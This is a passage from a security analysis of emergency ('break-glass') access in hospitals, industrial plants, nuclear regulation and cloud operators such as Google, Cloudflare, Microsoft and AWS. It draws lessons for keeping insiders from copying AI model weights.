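Actualisation produced about 1,800 cases a day, so spending two minutes reviewing each would have taken the hospitals 60 hours a day. Emergency access produced about two cases a day, which one person could investigate properly in a morning. The Norwegian health sector's code of conduct asks hospitals to follow up every emergency access as a deviation from normal practice. If both kinds of request had gone through a single button, reviewers would have had to pick out the 67 emergencies from 54,096 other requests.

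Hystad's thesis has similar evidence from Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where actualisation accounted for about 15% of opened documents. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the menu. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called it irritating and the other half said that one gets used to it.

The override menu in DIPS, a widely used Norwegian record system, helps to explain why. Its standard reasons include research, teaching, IT maintenance, quality control, a question from the patient's family and a consultation on another ward. Nearly all of these are parts of somebody's job that the access rules left out, rather than emergencies.

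### What people type when a box is in the way

The most recent large count comes from the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires, where any staff member with valid credentials could previously open any record. In July 2013 the hospital began using a pop-up window to ask for a reason when the user had no obvious connection with the patient. A family doctor who had seen the patient in the past 180 days, for example, or a nurse on the patient's ward could open the record without giving a reason. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues analysed the first year's 20.5 million record accesses in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (2015). Users had to justify 15% of them, or about three million.

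The 15% is close to the Norwegian rates, but the three figures don't measure quite the same thing, so the agreement may be partly luck. In Buenos Aires, a window prompted users for a reason, which was never checked. Rikshospitalet counted documents, while the central Norwegian study counted accesses to records. At all of these hospitals, even fairly detailed rules about who treats whom didn't cover a substantial part of the work.

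About a million of the Buenos Aires justifications were free text. Alassia and colleagues found that 52% of these were nonsense or acronyms of uncertain meaning. Most of the rest came from three routine activities that the rules didn't cover: nutrition staff looking at records (19%), referrals (12%) and billing (12%). The hospital planned to add these to its rules, so the free-text box was useful, though more for finding missing permissions than for checking individuals.

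Over the year, users moved away from free text. Alassia and colleagues think many had learned that "patient under my care" took only two clicks, and they compare this with alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to warnings they see too often. Another possible explanation they mention is that new trainee doctors start in June and July, so the first half of the study may have included more people who didn't yet know the system. Under either explanation, the log entries in the second half are tidier but not necessarily more accurate.

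### Drug cabinets and the missing pharmacist

Overriding a record system usually gives someone a permission they lack, but overriding a drug cabinet can remove another person's check, so it is more like a separation-of-duty override. Many hospital wards keep medicines in a computerised cabinet that restricts and tracks who takes what. Often, a pharmacist must review the doctor's order before the cabinet releases the drug for that patient. The override lets a nurse take the drug without waiting for the review, which is clearly justified if the patient has stopped breathing.

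The cabinets seem to do more good than harm. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 publications, including a French study in which dosing errors fell by 79% on a geriatric ward after the hospital introduced cabinets together with a dispensing robot. But the review also includes a 2023 article by Aschenbrenner, who warns that nurses often use the override when there is no emergency, and that this contributes to medication errors. In a 2019 review, Burton adds that users can come to trust the cabinet too much. If so, a nurse may still rely on the cabinet to prevent errors after overriding its safeguards.

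In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville died after a nurse used the override on a drug cabinet and took out the wrong drug. The nurse was looking for Versed, a sedative, to give the patient before a scan. Searching for that name found nothing because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse then used the override, which gave access to a wider range of drugs, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

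In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide, though nobody suggested that the nurse had meant to hurt the patient. The nurse had told the state nursing board that staff at the hospital overrode the cabinets every day, and the defence blamed delays and technical problems during a change of record systems. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the cabinet problems had ended weeks before the death. Even if that is right, staff who get into the habit of overriding cabinets during technical problems may well keep doing it after the problems are fixed.

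The cabinet recorded the withdrawal correctly. Investigators could use that record, but it did not help the patient, because the harm came within minutes and no one could undo it. Relying on a log to protect model weights has the same problem.

### Strict rules, slow systems, habit and snooping

A high override rate can have several causes, which can't be identified from the rate alone. Poor role design is the best documented cause. It explains why doctors in Porto couldn't open tests they had ordered and why nutritionists in Buenos Aires had to justify their access about 200,000 times in a year.

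Delay is a separate problem, because the normal route can be too slow even when the rule is right. Jung and colleagues include a Canadian study in which staff shortages and awkward stock-keeping hampered a new cabinet system. Its researchers blamed the hospital for ignoring how people worked. Habit then keeps the rate of emergency access up after the original cause has gone. The third of heavy users at Rikshospitalet who didn't consciously choose a reason from the menu had presumably read the options at first.

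Hystad cites a 2008 survey by Andresen and Aasland of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 17.6% admitted having read a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they couldn't defend professionally. The survey didn't establish how many of them had used an override. Many may not have needed one, because ordinary access tends to be wide.

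One could therefore defend the staff by arguing that high override rates mainly show that the rules are too strict. In the same survey, 26.5% of respondents said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing part of their work, and the reasons from Porto and Buenos Aires also support this view. A hospital would lose more than it gained by disciplining people for getting round a rule that stops them from treating patients.

 

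But overly strict rules also make snooping harder to detect, because an improper override looks like thousands of proper ones. Loosening the rules doesn't necessarily help. In 2012, Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway introduced a newer scheme that ties access to decisions about treatment. If a surgeon decides that a patient should return in a year, that decision later gives whichever doctor does the check-up access to the record. This is a sensible way to turn exceptions into ordinary permissions. But staff found the remaining overrides cumbersome, and Hystad reports that the hospital gave them wider access than it had first intended. Widening access this way lowers the override rate, but it replaces exceptions that someone could review with standing access that nobody has to explain.

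Stricter monitoring can also deter staff from reading what they should. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading something they ought to have read because the system would record it. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way.

### What carries over to model weights

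The hospital default of allowing access when in doubt doesn't suit AI training clusters, because a wrong refusal there rarely endangers anyone. Wrongly granting access also does less harm in a hospital than on a training cluster. The loss of confidentiality is permanent, as Alassia and colleagues point out, but it usually affects one patient at a time.

The Porto system had 2,300 active users, but an AI company can limit access to its weights to a short list of people. It could then give each use the kind of attention that the Norwegian hospitals could give only to their 67 emergencies.

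The lesson about counting overrides also applies to model weights. If operators use break-glass access every week to reconnect storage, the company should give the storage role that permission or make it available through an ordinary just-in-time request. Widening access to the weights instead would repeat Sørlandet's mistake with a more valuable asset. Storage repairs and weight access also need separate overrides, so that reviewers don't have to pick out a rare request for the weights from among forty restarts.

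Requiring users to type a reason for access gives little protection against an insider. Honest clinicians entered nonsense to save a few seconds, and a thief would take the time to invent a plausible reason, such as a storage fault.

The drug cabinets suggest a more practical worry about two-party control, which is that people are most likely to skip a second person's check when it is slow and they are in a hurry. An engineer with a stalled cluster at two in the morning is in much the same position as a nurse waiting for a pharmacist. If the company wants the engineer to wait for an approver, it has to pay someone to be on duty at that hour.

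## How do industrial plants provide for emergencies?

Power stations and chemical plants usually have operators on duty, even at two in the morning. The operators sit at consoles in a control room, watch a physical process and correct it, sometimes within seconds. Locking the screen after ten idle minutes or blocking an account after three wrong passwords is reasonable on an office computer, but on an operator's console either setting could help cause an accident. For example, it could delay an operator who has to open a relief valve because the pressure in a vessel is climbing.

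An industrial plant's control system moves valves and motors, so a failed login can itself be a hazard. Clinicians also work under time pressure, but a hospital record system mostly controls who can read about a patient. Plant rules exempt the most urgent actions from access checks and allow overrides in emergencies that leave at least a little time to decide.

### Actions that a login must not block

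The main international security standard for industrial plants is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), better known as IEC 62443-3-3. All its requirements are subject to the constraint that security measures must not block essential functions, which are roughly those that keep people and equipment safe and the process running.

Several of the requirements allow for emergencies. Operators have to identify themselves, but authentication must not hinder emergency actions. The system has to limit failed logins and lock idle sessions, with exceptions for consoles where an operator may need to respond at once.

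The operator has standing access to the valve, so none of this is break-glass access. The plant accepts the risk of misuse because wrongly denying the operator access could be worse. It can offset some of that risk by controlling who enters the room.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, SP 800-82 (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), similarly advises that access enforcement should not harm the plant's operation, and that physical access control may compensate for missing controls in the software. A locked control room is one example. Anyone who enters the room can use whatever is logged in, however, and csf.tools, which reproduces this guidance, notes that physical control may be too coarse when different users need different functions.

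A locked room would be a poor substitute for software controls on a training cluster. Someone let in to restart a service could also read the weights, and the engineer on call is probably at home, away from the room.

### A supervisor's override and a second approver

For less urgent actions, IEC 62443-3-3 includes both an override and a form of two-party control. Both are enhancements to requirement SR 2.1, on enforcing permissions. The standard has four security levels, and higher levels require more enhancements. From level 3, a supervisor must be able to manually override a user's current authorisations for a configurable time or sequence of events. At level 4, the system must also support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process.

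The supervisor override is a role override with a built-in end. Ending it after a sequence of events is a useful compromise between a fixed timer and a session that the user has to close. A plant could let the override last until a particular pump has restarted. On a cluster, it could last until the storage service's status returns to healthy, preferably with a time limit in case the service never recovers.

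A level 4 system has to support both supervisor override and dual approval, so whoever configures it has to make sure that an override can't replace the second approval. An override involves two people if an operator requests it and a supervisor agrees, but only one if a supervisor overrides their own authorisations.

Plants can't assume that their software supports supervisor override or dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a control-system product, lists "Fail" for both under the matching component requirements. This is only one product, and a plant might add the functions some other way. For older equipment, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024) lets owners use compensating measures where a system lacks the technical capability, which often means relying on procedures and locked doors.

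### The power grid's list of exceptions

Grid operators face slower emergencies. After a hurricane damages a substation, for example, a repair crew may arrive from another utility without the host's security training or authorisation to touch the equipment. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which apply to the North American grid, normally require both.

The utility can get round this by declaring CIP Exceptional Circumstance. NERC's *Modifications to address CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2017), a consultation paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the standards, gives the definition. The situation must involve or threaten at least one condition from a list, or a similar one. The list includes:

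- a risk of injury or death, a natural disaster or civil unrest
- an existing or imminent failure of hardware, software or equipment
- a cyber security incident that requires emergency assistance
- a response by emergency services, or the use of a mutual assistance agreement
- a large-scale shortage of staff

The condition must also affect safety or the reliability of the bulk power system. A broken disk is therefore not enough by itself.

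ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2023), a column by a consultant at a regional body that oversees compliance, explains how this worked under the standards of 2018. (The column gives the consultant's own views, which bind nobody.) The standards let a utility suspend duties in six areas:

1. security training before a person gets access
2. authorisation of electronic access, physical access and access to protected information
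3. escorting visitors and logging their visits
4. keeping security event logs for the required period
5. testing a new high-impact system for vulnerabilities before putting it into use
6. controls on temporarily connected devices

Other duties stay in force, so the utility may skip the repair crew's training but not their background checks, even though it has no more time for one than for the other. ReliabilityFirst advises utilities to plan ahead for this, let the crew in anyway and report the violation afterwards. That is sensible during an outage, but the rule is badly drafted because it leads careful utilities to plan to break it.

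In 2017, NERC's drafting team proposed adding background checks and the logging of logins to the list. It argued that logging may be impossible if a facility is damaged or destroyed. That reason applies only when the logger has stopped working, but the proposed wording would have excused a utility from logging during any declared circumstance, even if the logger still worked. A similar exemption for model weights would help an insider access them without leaving a record.

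The team considered letting utilities suspend any requirement as needed, but rejected the idea because the enforcement programme would have had to treat each declaration as a potential violation. Under the closed list, a utility that declares the circumstance properly and follows its own policy still complies with the standards. A closed list therefore protects honest staff as well as the equipment, because staff know beforehand which rules they may set aside.

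ReliabilityFirst also gives examples of what doesn't qualify for the exception, such as a utility leaving too little time for a vulnerability test or buying too little disk space to keep its logs. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't count having no approver on shift as an emergency.

A utility may declare the circumstance before, during or after the emergency. Once the emergency is over, staff should return the system to normal and repair any weakness the response left behind, for example by changing any passwords given to the visiting crew. The utility should finish this work before it terminates the circumstance, because it may have to report any violation it finds afterwards. The record should cover why the utility needed the exception, the important dates, everything staff did during the response, how they returned the system to normal and how they dealt with possible non-compliance.

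This approach would work badly for model weights. Changing passwords afterwards doesn't recover a copied file, and if people may declare an emergency after the fact, a thief can copy the weights and then claim there was an emergency.

In March 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved 11 modified CIP standards in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The order also responds to concerns about the phrase "per system capability", which FERC describes as a self-implementing exception. A utility can presumably rely on such an exception without declaring anything, so its use would leave less of a record than an Exceptional Circumstance.

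### One senior operator

US nuclear plants work under stricter rules, and their emergency provision is much shorter. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* repeat the test for plants licensed under newer rules, and it has three parts:

1. There is an emergency.
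2. The action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
3. No action within the licence that could give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

Under the third part, staff have to act on any lawful alternative they can see, but they don't have to prove that none existed, which would be impossible in the middle of an accident. The second part is stricter, since neither money nor lost production counts.

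Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure "as a minimum". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that this sets the lowest rank that may decide. If more senior staff are available, they make the decision, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the agreement of someone who has one. An industry template had called for both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree. The Commission replied that plants could adopt this stricter process but didn't have to.

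The strictest of these regimes lets one person decide, which counts against any general claim that an emergency power is unsafe unless two people share it. But an engineer who logs in alone from home to read a file is in quite a different position from the senior operator, who is licensed, works in a plant with other staff around, and has this power in order to prevent a release of radiation.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.55(p)) also allow a plant to suspend security measures, such as searches and locked doors, under the same test and with the same level of approval. They allow suspension in severe weather that endangers the security staff as well, but the senior operator must then also have input from the security supervisor or manager. The plant must reinstate the measures as soon as conditions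 permit, and must document and report every suspension.

The minimum rank for approval can change with the hazard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc., Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (2015) exempted a permanently closed plant from the requirement that a licensed senior operator approve such suspensions. The newer licensing rules similarly let a certified fuel handler approve a departure once a plant has permanently shut down and removed the fuel from its reactor.

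A separate provision in the Code of Federal Regulations allows a plant to depart from its licence in a national security emergency. The plant can't declare this kind of emergency itself, because only an act of Congress or a government order or directive can establish one.

These rules may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed in June to replace prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones and to revise how plants report security events. The agency extended the comment period in July, in *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026).

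### When the rules ask for more people

The same nuclear security regulation requires two people for several other actions. Each plant has two alarm stations, and an operator in one can't switch off a lock or change the status of a detector unless the operator in the other agrees. If the plant learns of a credible threat to the site, it must also apply a two-person rule in its vital areas, such as the control room, so that nobody is alone there.

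Under this second rule, an emergency adds a control, which is the reverse of break-glass access. This suggests that "emergency" is too broad a word for an access policy. An equipment failure is a reason to let people in quickly, while a suspected intruder or insider is a reason to check them more carefully, even though the same engineer may respond to both. On a training cluster, an intrusion alert could reasonably tighten the rules for weight access while leaving the rules for isolating machines loose.

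The regulation's tightest controls apply to fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which plants must protect from theft because it contains plutonium. Plants must keep the equipment that moves this fuel disabled unless they have authorised a movement. To remove the locks on the equipment, staff need approval from both the security shift supervisor and the operations shift manager, who represent different departments. Anyone who needs access to the equipment works under a two-person, line-of-sight rule, and an armed officer watches until the power is off and the locks are back on.

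Under the Code of Federal Regulations, one senior operator may depart from the licence to protect the public, but unlocking the equipment that moves plutonium fuel requires two approvals. The suspension rule covers "any security measures" in the section, so in principle a senior operator could suspend the fuel rules too. However, it is hard to think of an emergency in which protecting the public would immediately require moving fresh fuel without a second approval.

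Fresh plutonium fuel is probably the closest thing in a power plant to model weights, since the main worry about both is theft. Fuel is easier to guard in one respect, because the plant must record where each assembly is stored and a theft leaves an empty space, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Who decides, what remains, how it ends and who hears

The emergency powers differ more in how they end and who hears about them than in who may use them.

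| | Supervisor override (IEC 62443-3-3) | CIP Exceptional Circumstance | Nuclear security suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares it | A supervisor | Whoever the utility's policy names | A licensed senior operator or someone more senior |
| Which protections survive | Those the supervisor leaves in place | All duties outside the listed areas | All measures that the emergency doesn't require the plant to suspend |
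| How it ends | After a set time or sequence of events | The utility ends it after recovery and repairs | The plant restores the measures as soon as conditions permit |
| Who hears of it | SR 2.1 names nobody | The utility keeps a record; ReliabilityFirst suggests telling its enforcement staff | The regulator |

Only the supervisor override ends without anyone deciding that the emergency is over. The other two rely on people to notice and say so, which is reasonable after a hurricane, when hundreds of people want things back to normal. A malicious insider would want to keep emergency access to weights, so that access should end automatically, and an engineer who needs more time can ask again.

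Reporting also works differently in the three cases. A nuclear plant reports to an outside body that can inspect it and take away its licence, so the person who approved a suspension can't quietly close the matter. An AI company that reviews its own overrides has no outside reviewer unless it appoints one, but it can at least send notice of an override to people who don't work for the engineer's manager.

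### Stopping a run and copying its weights

Plants give people instant access mainly so that they can make a process safe. The equivalent on a training cluster is a command to stop a run, isolate a machine or cut a network connection. If an intruder is copying the weights, each minute of delay lets more data out, so the person who notices should be able to cut the connection without waiting for an approver. An insider could misuse this power, but a false stop idles machines and loses the work done since the run last saved its progress, and the company can then restart the run.

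A stop command therefore needs no break-glass procedure. The company can give every operator ordinary permission to use it, as plants do, and can log each use and send an alert.

Reading or copying the weights is different because delay usually costs little. Suppose the stalled cluster has 10,000 chips that cost the company $2 an hour each. A ten-minute wait for an approver then costs about $3,300. Such waits add up over a year of incidents, but the total is small compared with the loss of the model. The nuclear test wouldn't permit skipping approval either, because the stalled run threatens nobody's safety and an action within the rules, phoning the sleeping colleague, is immediately apparent.

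AI companies may someday face an emergency in which someone has to read or move weights within seconds, but that seems a weak reason to let one person copy the weights at any time. Such an emergency could arise if an attacker were destroying the only copy, for example, and a company can prepare for that with protected backups, much as the grid rules expect utilities to plan for what they can foresee.

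The harder problem is technical. The separation works only if permission to stop a machine doesn't include permission to read what is on it, and on many computer systems an administrator account can do both. If the company's emergency stop is an administrator password in an envelope, everyone who can stop the run can also take the weights.

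## How do cloud operators let engineers in during an outage?

Google avoids relying on an all-powerful administrator password by letting hardly anyone log in to a live machine. Instead, engineers ask software to run particular commands for them, and they usually need a colleague's approval even in an emergency. Google's description of this arrangement, last updated in June 2024, is probably the fullest public account by any operator, though Google warns that its policies may change.

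Several large outages have tested such arrangements when the network or the login system was broken.

### Automation first

Google's controls follow a principle called Zero Touch Prod, where "prod" is short for production, the live systems that serve users. According to *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), every change to production must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by a person through an audited break-glass mechanism.

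Czapiński and Wolafka, who are Google engineers, worry about malicious insiders but also about typing errors, such as shutting down the wrong cluster. They support the rule with some simple arithmetic. A healthy on-call rotation has 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

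*1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ*

That comes to about 1.4% for 14 people and 75% for 1,400. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the same calculation applies to theft and is a good reason to limit how many people can reach model weights.

### A proxy that runs the command

If automation can't do the job, the engineer normally uses a safe proxy, a tool that runs a fixed set of commands on a person's behalf so that the person needs no direct login. In its 2020 book on security and reliability, Google follows a command to stop a running program:

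1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy from a workstation.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a group of lead administrators.
4. Once it has the approval, the proxy runs the command and returns the output.

Outside break-glass situations, the servers reject administrative commands that don't come through the proxy. Harmless commands, such as checking a service's memory use, can run without approval, so engineers don't have to interrupt a colleague for every command.

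A proxy can also limit how fast people do things, which Czapiński and Wolafka mention as a way to stop someone from copying user data in bulk. On a training cluster, a proxy could enforce an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a protected environment.

The second person's approval is most useful when the command is narrow because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, an approver can be much more confident about a specific action than about a broad grant of access. They also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager's request, in which case the approval adds little.

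### Temporary membership, with a live emergency as the reason

Some repairs need more access than the proxy offers. At Google, the permissions for a service belong to a production role, whose members can read, change or delete the service's data and run programs with its authority. Engineers used to be permanent members. Under controls that Google calls No Persons, or NoPe, they can instead be eligible for membership, which gives them no access until they request it.

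Google engineers request access through a procedure called access on demand. The engineer gives a business justification, another authorised person approves it, and the engineer joins the role for a limited time, typically less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must also refer to an ongoing production emergency.

That last condition improves on the free-text boxes that hospital staff filled with nonsense, because the approver can look up the incident. An insider would have to wait for a real emergency or cause one, and would still need approval.

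Google applies the strictest version to what it calls foundational services, such as the systems that manage identity and access. Nobody may enter these alone, even in an emergency. Google says many other services, including its Spanner database, have the same protection, but that it is still working to make adoption easier for the rest.

Under these rules, the storage fault would count as the live emergency, but the engineer with the stalled training run would still have to wake somebody up.

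### Logging in to the machine itself

A shell lets a person type any command the machine will accept, usually over a connection called SSH. Shell access is the hardest kind to limit or audit. Google kept it for years because engineers needed it to find obscure faults, it was useful for teaching, and the better tools might be unavailable in a disaster.

Google has since removed shell access to production machines for most staff. It gave teams with predictable needs small purpose-built interfaces, and teams with less predictable needs a proxy that checks each command. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell with a second person's approval, and Google logs complete transcripts of emergency sessions.

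Google allows one exception to the approval rule, which is that a person may open a shell alone to end a lockout. Google generates the keys for this through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. It also logs these sessions in full.

Google doesn't say how many people are needed to get the hardware out of storage. If two are needed, no one can begin alone, even though one person does the typing. Google also doesn't explain where the transcript goes if the lockout has taken down the logging system too.

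The slides by Czapiński and Wolafka give an idea of what engineers might try before reaching for those keys. They list a fallback for each part that might fail:

- If the approval service is down, call the engineers who run it, or ask to act alone and give a reason, which should probably alert the security team.
- If something the proxy depends on is down, call its engineers or put the proxy into a break-glass mode, for example one that saves the audit log locally.
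- If the proxy itself is down, request temporary membership of the production group.

This order is sensible because each fallback drops only the safeguard that has already failed. If the log server fails, for instance, the company can still require a second approver. The approval service is the weak point, because anyone who can take it down may be able to act alone.

Barrett and colleagues recommend "panic rooms", specific locations with extra physical security, for when the network's own access controls fail. Google normally gives people no extra trust for being inside its offices, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this fallback does rely on location.

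### What the 13% estimate covers

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or lessened about 13% of outages. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for classifying outages, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (the reports engineers write after an outage) and extrapolated to the rest. They say the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the scheme.

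The figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on judgements about what would have happened, not on a comparison of outages before and after the change. It combines outages that the scheme would have prevented with those it would only have made milder. The set of outages it is based on is also uncertain. The slides refer to "all outages in scope", whereas Google's book refers to all "Google-evaluated outages", which could be a different set.

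The method also seems to count only benefits, so an outage prolonged by a failed proxy wouldn't reduce the 13%. The figure covers automation and rate limits as well as emergency access, so nobody can tell how much emergency access contributed. It doesn't reflect insider theft, since quietly copying a file doesn't cause an outage.

### Running code that nobody has reviewed

An engineer who can't read protected data may still be able to start a program that can. At Google, each program (or "job") runs under a service identity, which determines what data it can access. Borg, the system that runs jobs on Google's clusters, starts a job only after a check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB).

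According to Google's description of BAB, last updated in May 2024, when an employee submits a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the job meets the service's policy. By default, the policy requires code from an approved location in Google's repository and a signed record tracing the program back to that code. Someone other than the author has generally reviewed the code there. If the job passes, the controller issues a certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services.

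In an outage, the fix may be code that nobody has had time to review, or BAB itself may have failed and be blocking every job. In either case, the engineer can use an emergency flag to deploy anyway, with a justification. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Another process checks jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that don't meet the current policy.

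The snapshot is much better evidence than a typed reason because a reviewer can see what the program was written to do. But Google doesn't mention a second approver for the emergency flag. NoPe might require one for the access the engineer needs to deploy the job. If no second person has to approve either step, a job that copies weights could finish before anyone opens the notification.

BAB has another gap that is relevant to training clusters. Google says that reviewing code before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, so it uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't describe them.

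### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. An audit tool failed to stop the command because of a bug. Facebook (2021) explains that its DNS servers, which translate web names into addresses, then stopped advertising their own location, as they do whenever they lose contact with the data centres. As a result, nobody could find the servers, even though they still worked.

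Facebook's engineers had lost both their normal network route into the data centres and the out-of-band route, a separate connection for emergencies. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had failed along with DNS. The company therefore sent people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders delayed their entry. Once they were inside, the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

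Data Center Dynamics put Facebook's outage at seven hours and reported that employees were locked out of their offices too. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers couldn't get into the data centres, while Facebook says only that getting in was slow. Facebook doesn't break down the delay, so it is unclear how much of the seven hours engineers spent trying to get in.

Facebook argued the next day that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a fair argument for strict access controls, but it doesn't justify repair tools that stopped working without DNS, which slowed recovery without obviously making anything safer. An AI company could accept delays from the controls that protect its weights and still remove delays from dependencies that don't improve security.

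### Google, June 2019

Google's outage of 2 June 2019 began at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, when maintenance software shut down the programs that controlled the network in several locations at once. The network kept running for a few minutes, then lost much of its capacity. Google Cloud (2019) reports that the alarm reached engineers within two minutes, but that their debugging tools failed because they shared the congested network with other traffic.

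The engineers had backup plans. Some travelled to secure facilities built to withstand catastrophic failures, and Google lowered the priority of less important traffic. The plans worked but took time to carry out. Engineers found the cause at 1:01 p.m., 76 minutes after the outage began.

Full service returned at 4:10 p.m., more than three hours after that, so most of the outage came after the engineers knew what was wrong. The shutdown had destroyed configuration data, which they had to rebuild and send out again. Better emergency access might have shortened the first 76 minutes but would have had little effect on the rest.

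No access rule had turned anyone away. The tools simply shared a road with the traffic jam they were supposed to clear.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's engineers seem to have had little trouble getting in during the outage of 12 June 2025. A policy change with blank fields crashed Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised and within quota, around the world. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had finished rolling out the remedy within 40 minutes, although the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

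The remedy was a "red button", a switch that the developers had included in case they needed to turn the new code off. This is about as narrow as emergency access can be, because the switch only disables one faulty feature and doesn't let the person who presses it read anything.

The customers fared worse. Cloudflare sells a service called Access, which other companies use to control who can log in to their internal systems. Hartman and Desai (2025) report in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that Access relied on a storage service that relied partly on an outside cloud provider. They don't name the provider, but the failures coincided with Google's. When the provider failed, Access rejected every login that depended on a person's identity, though logins that used a service token or a certificate still worked. Cloudflare's outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes.

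During the outage, the emergency override for disconnecting users' devices from one of Cloudflare's products failed because it depended on the same broken storage. Cloudflare Access blocked new logins, but people with SSH sessions already open could keep working, and the command logs Cloudflare was supposed to keep for those sessions were not saved. It would be safer to end any session that can reach model weights when its logging stops.

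According to *Google cloud outage causing multiple issues* (2025), a report by the software hosting company GitLab, staff couldn't open a support case because Google's web console was down, so they turned to Slack and email. GitLab's handbook was also offline, and staff struggled to remember the escalation procedure and the company's customer number. The handbook came back about 50 minutes after they had opened the incident. GitLab concluded that it needed offline copies.

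### Cloudflare widens its emergency access

Cloudflare had two more global outages later that year, on 18 November and 5 December. The company acknowledges in *Code Orange* (2025) that in both cases its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. It protects its internal systems with the products it sells, so a failure of those products can also lock out the staff who have to fix them.

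Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had finished reworking its procedures. Previously, only a few people could use the break-glass routes, which reached few tools. It has now built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and made emergency access more widely available. On 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people.

This is probably the right direction for a company that mainly fears downtime, but Czapiński and Wolafka's calculations suggest it would be the wrong one for model weights.

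### What Microsoft and AWS tell their customers

Few companies have anything like Google's proxies. The guidance that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) give customers is mostly about how to get in when the normal login fails.

Microsoft recommends having at least two emergency accounts with the highest role, Global Administrator, and exempting them from sign-in policies that might block them. The accounts should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so that they don't depend on the customer's own login servers, and should use a different sign-in method from the other administrators' accounts. For example, if the other administrators approve logins on a phone app, the emergency accounts should use a physical security key.

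Customers should keep the emergency accounts' credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* adds dual-control procedures for securing them. Every sign-in should alert other administrators, for instance by email and text message. Customers should test the accounts and alerts at least every 90 days and whenever relevant staff change. They should also change the safe combinations regularly and after anyone who knows them leaves.

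These are good precautions, but nearly all of them apply before or after the session, and during it one person holds the most powerful role in the organisation.

AWS puts more emphasis on what has failed. Its *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends that customers design a process for each kind of failure, such as the loss of the identity provider, the service through which staff normally sign in. AWS's *Break glass access* covers the loss of the identity provider, a security incident there, and a disaster in which the company loses its whole cloud team. It recommends a highly restricted group of emergency users and alarms for any use of the emergency roles.

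AWS also accepts break-glass access when the usual administrator isn't available for an urgent task. This condition is looser than a lockout, since it might be met when the administrator is asleep. An AI company that adopted this wording for weights would give people a reason to wait until the approver was unavailable.

AWS's emergency routes differ in how much still has to work:

| Route | What it can do without | What it still needs |
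|---|---|---|
| Direct sign-in through the identity provider | IAM Identity Center, AWS's central login service | The identity provider and AWS's core permission system |
| Break-glass route to a Kubernetes cluster | The identity provider | AWS's own services |

AWS's *Emergency access* page describes the direct route. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, an administrator of the identity provider switches to this route by turning on a prepared connection, and staff ask by email or chat to join a temporary group. If the chat system uses the same failed login, they will have to phone.

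The Kubernetes route still works when the identity provider is unavailable because, according to AWS, nothing in the exchange "consults an external directory". AWS's own services confirm who the caller is, and the cluster checks a list of permitted callers stored on its own control machines.

### Keeping the emergency path independent

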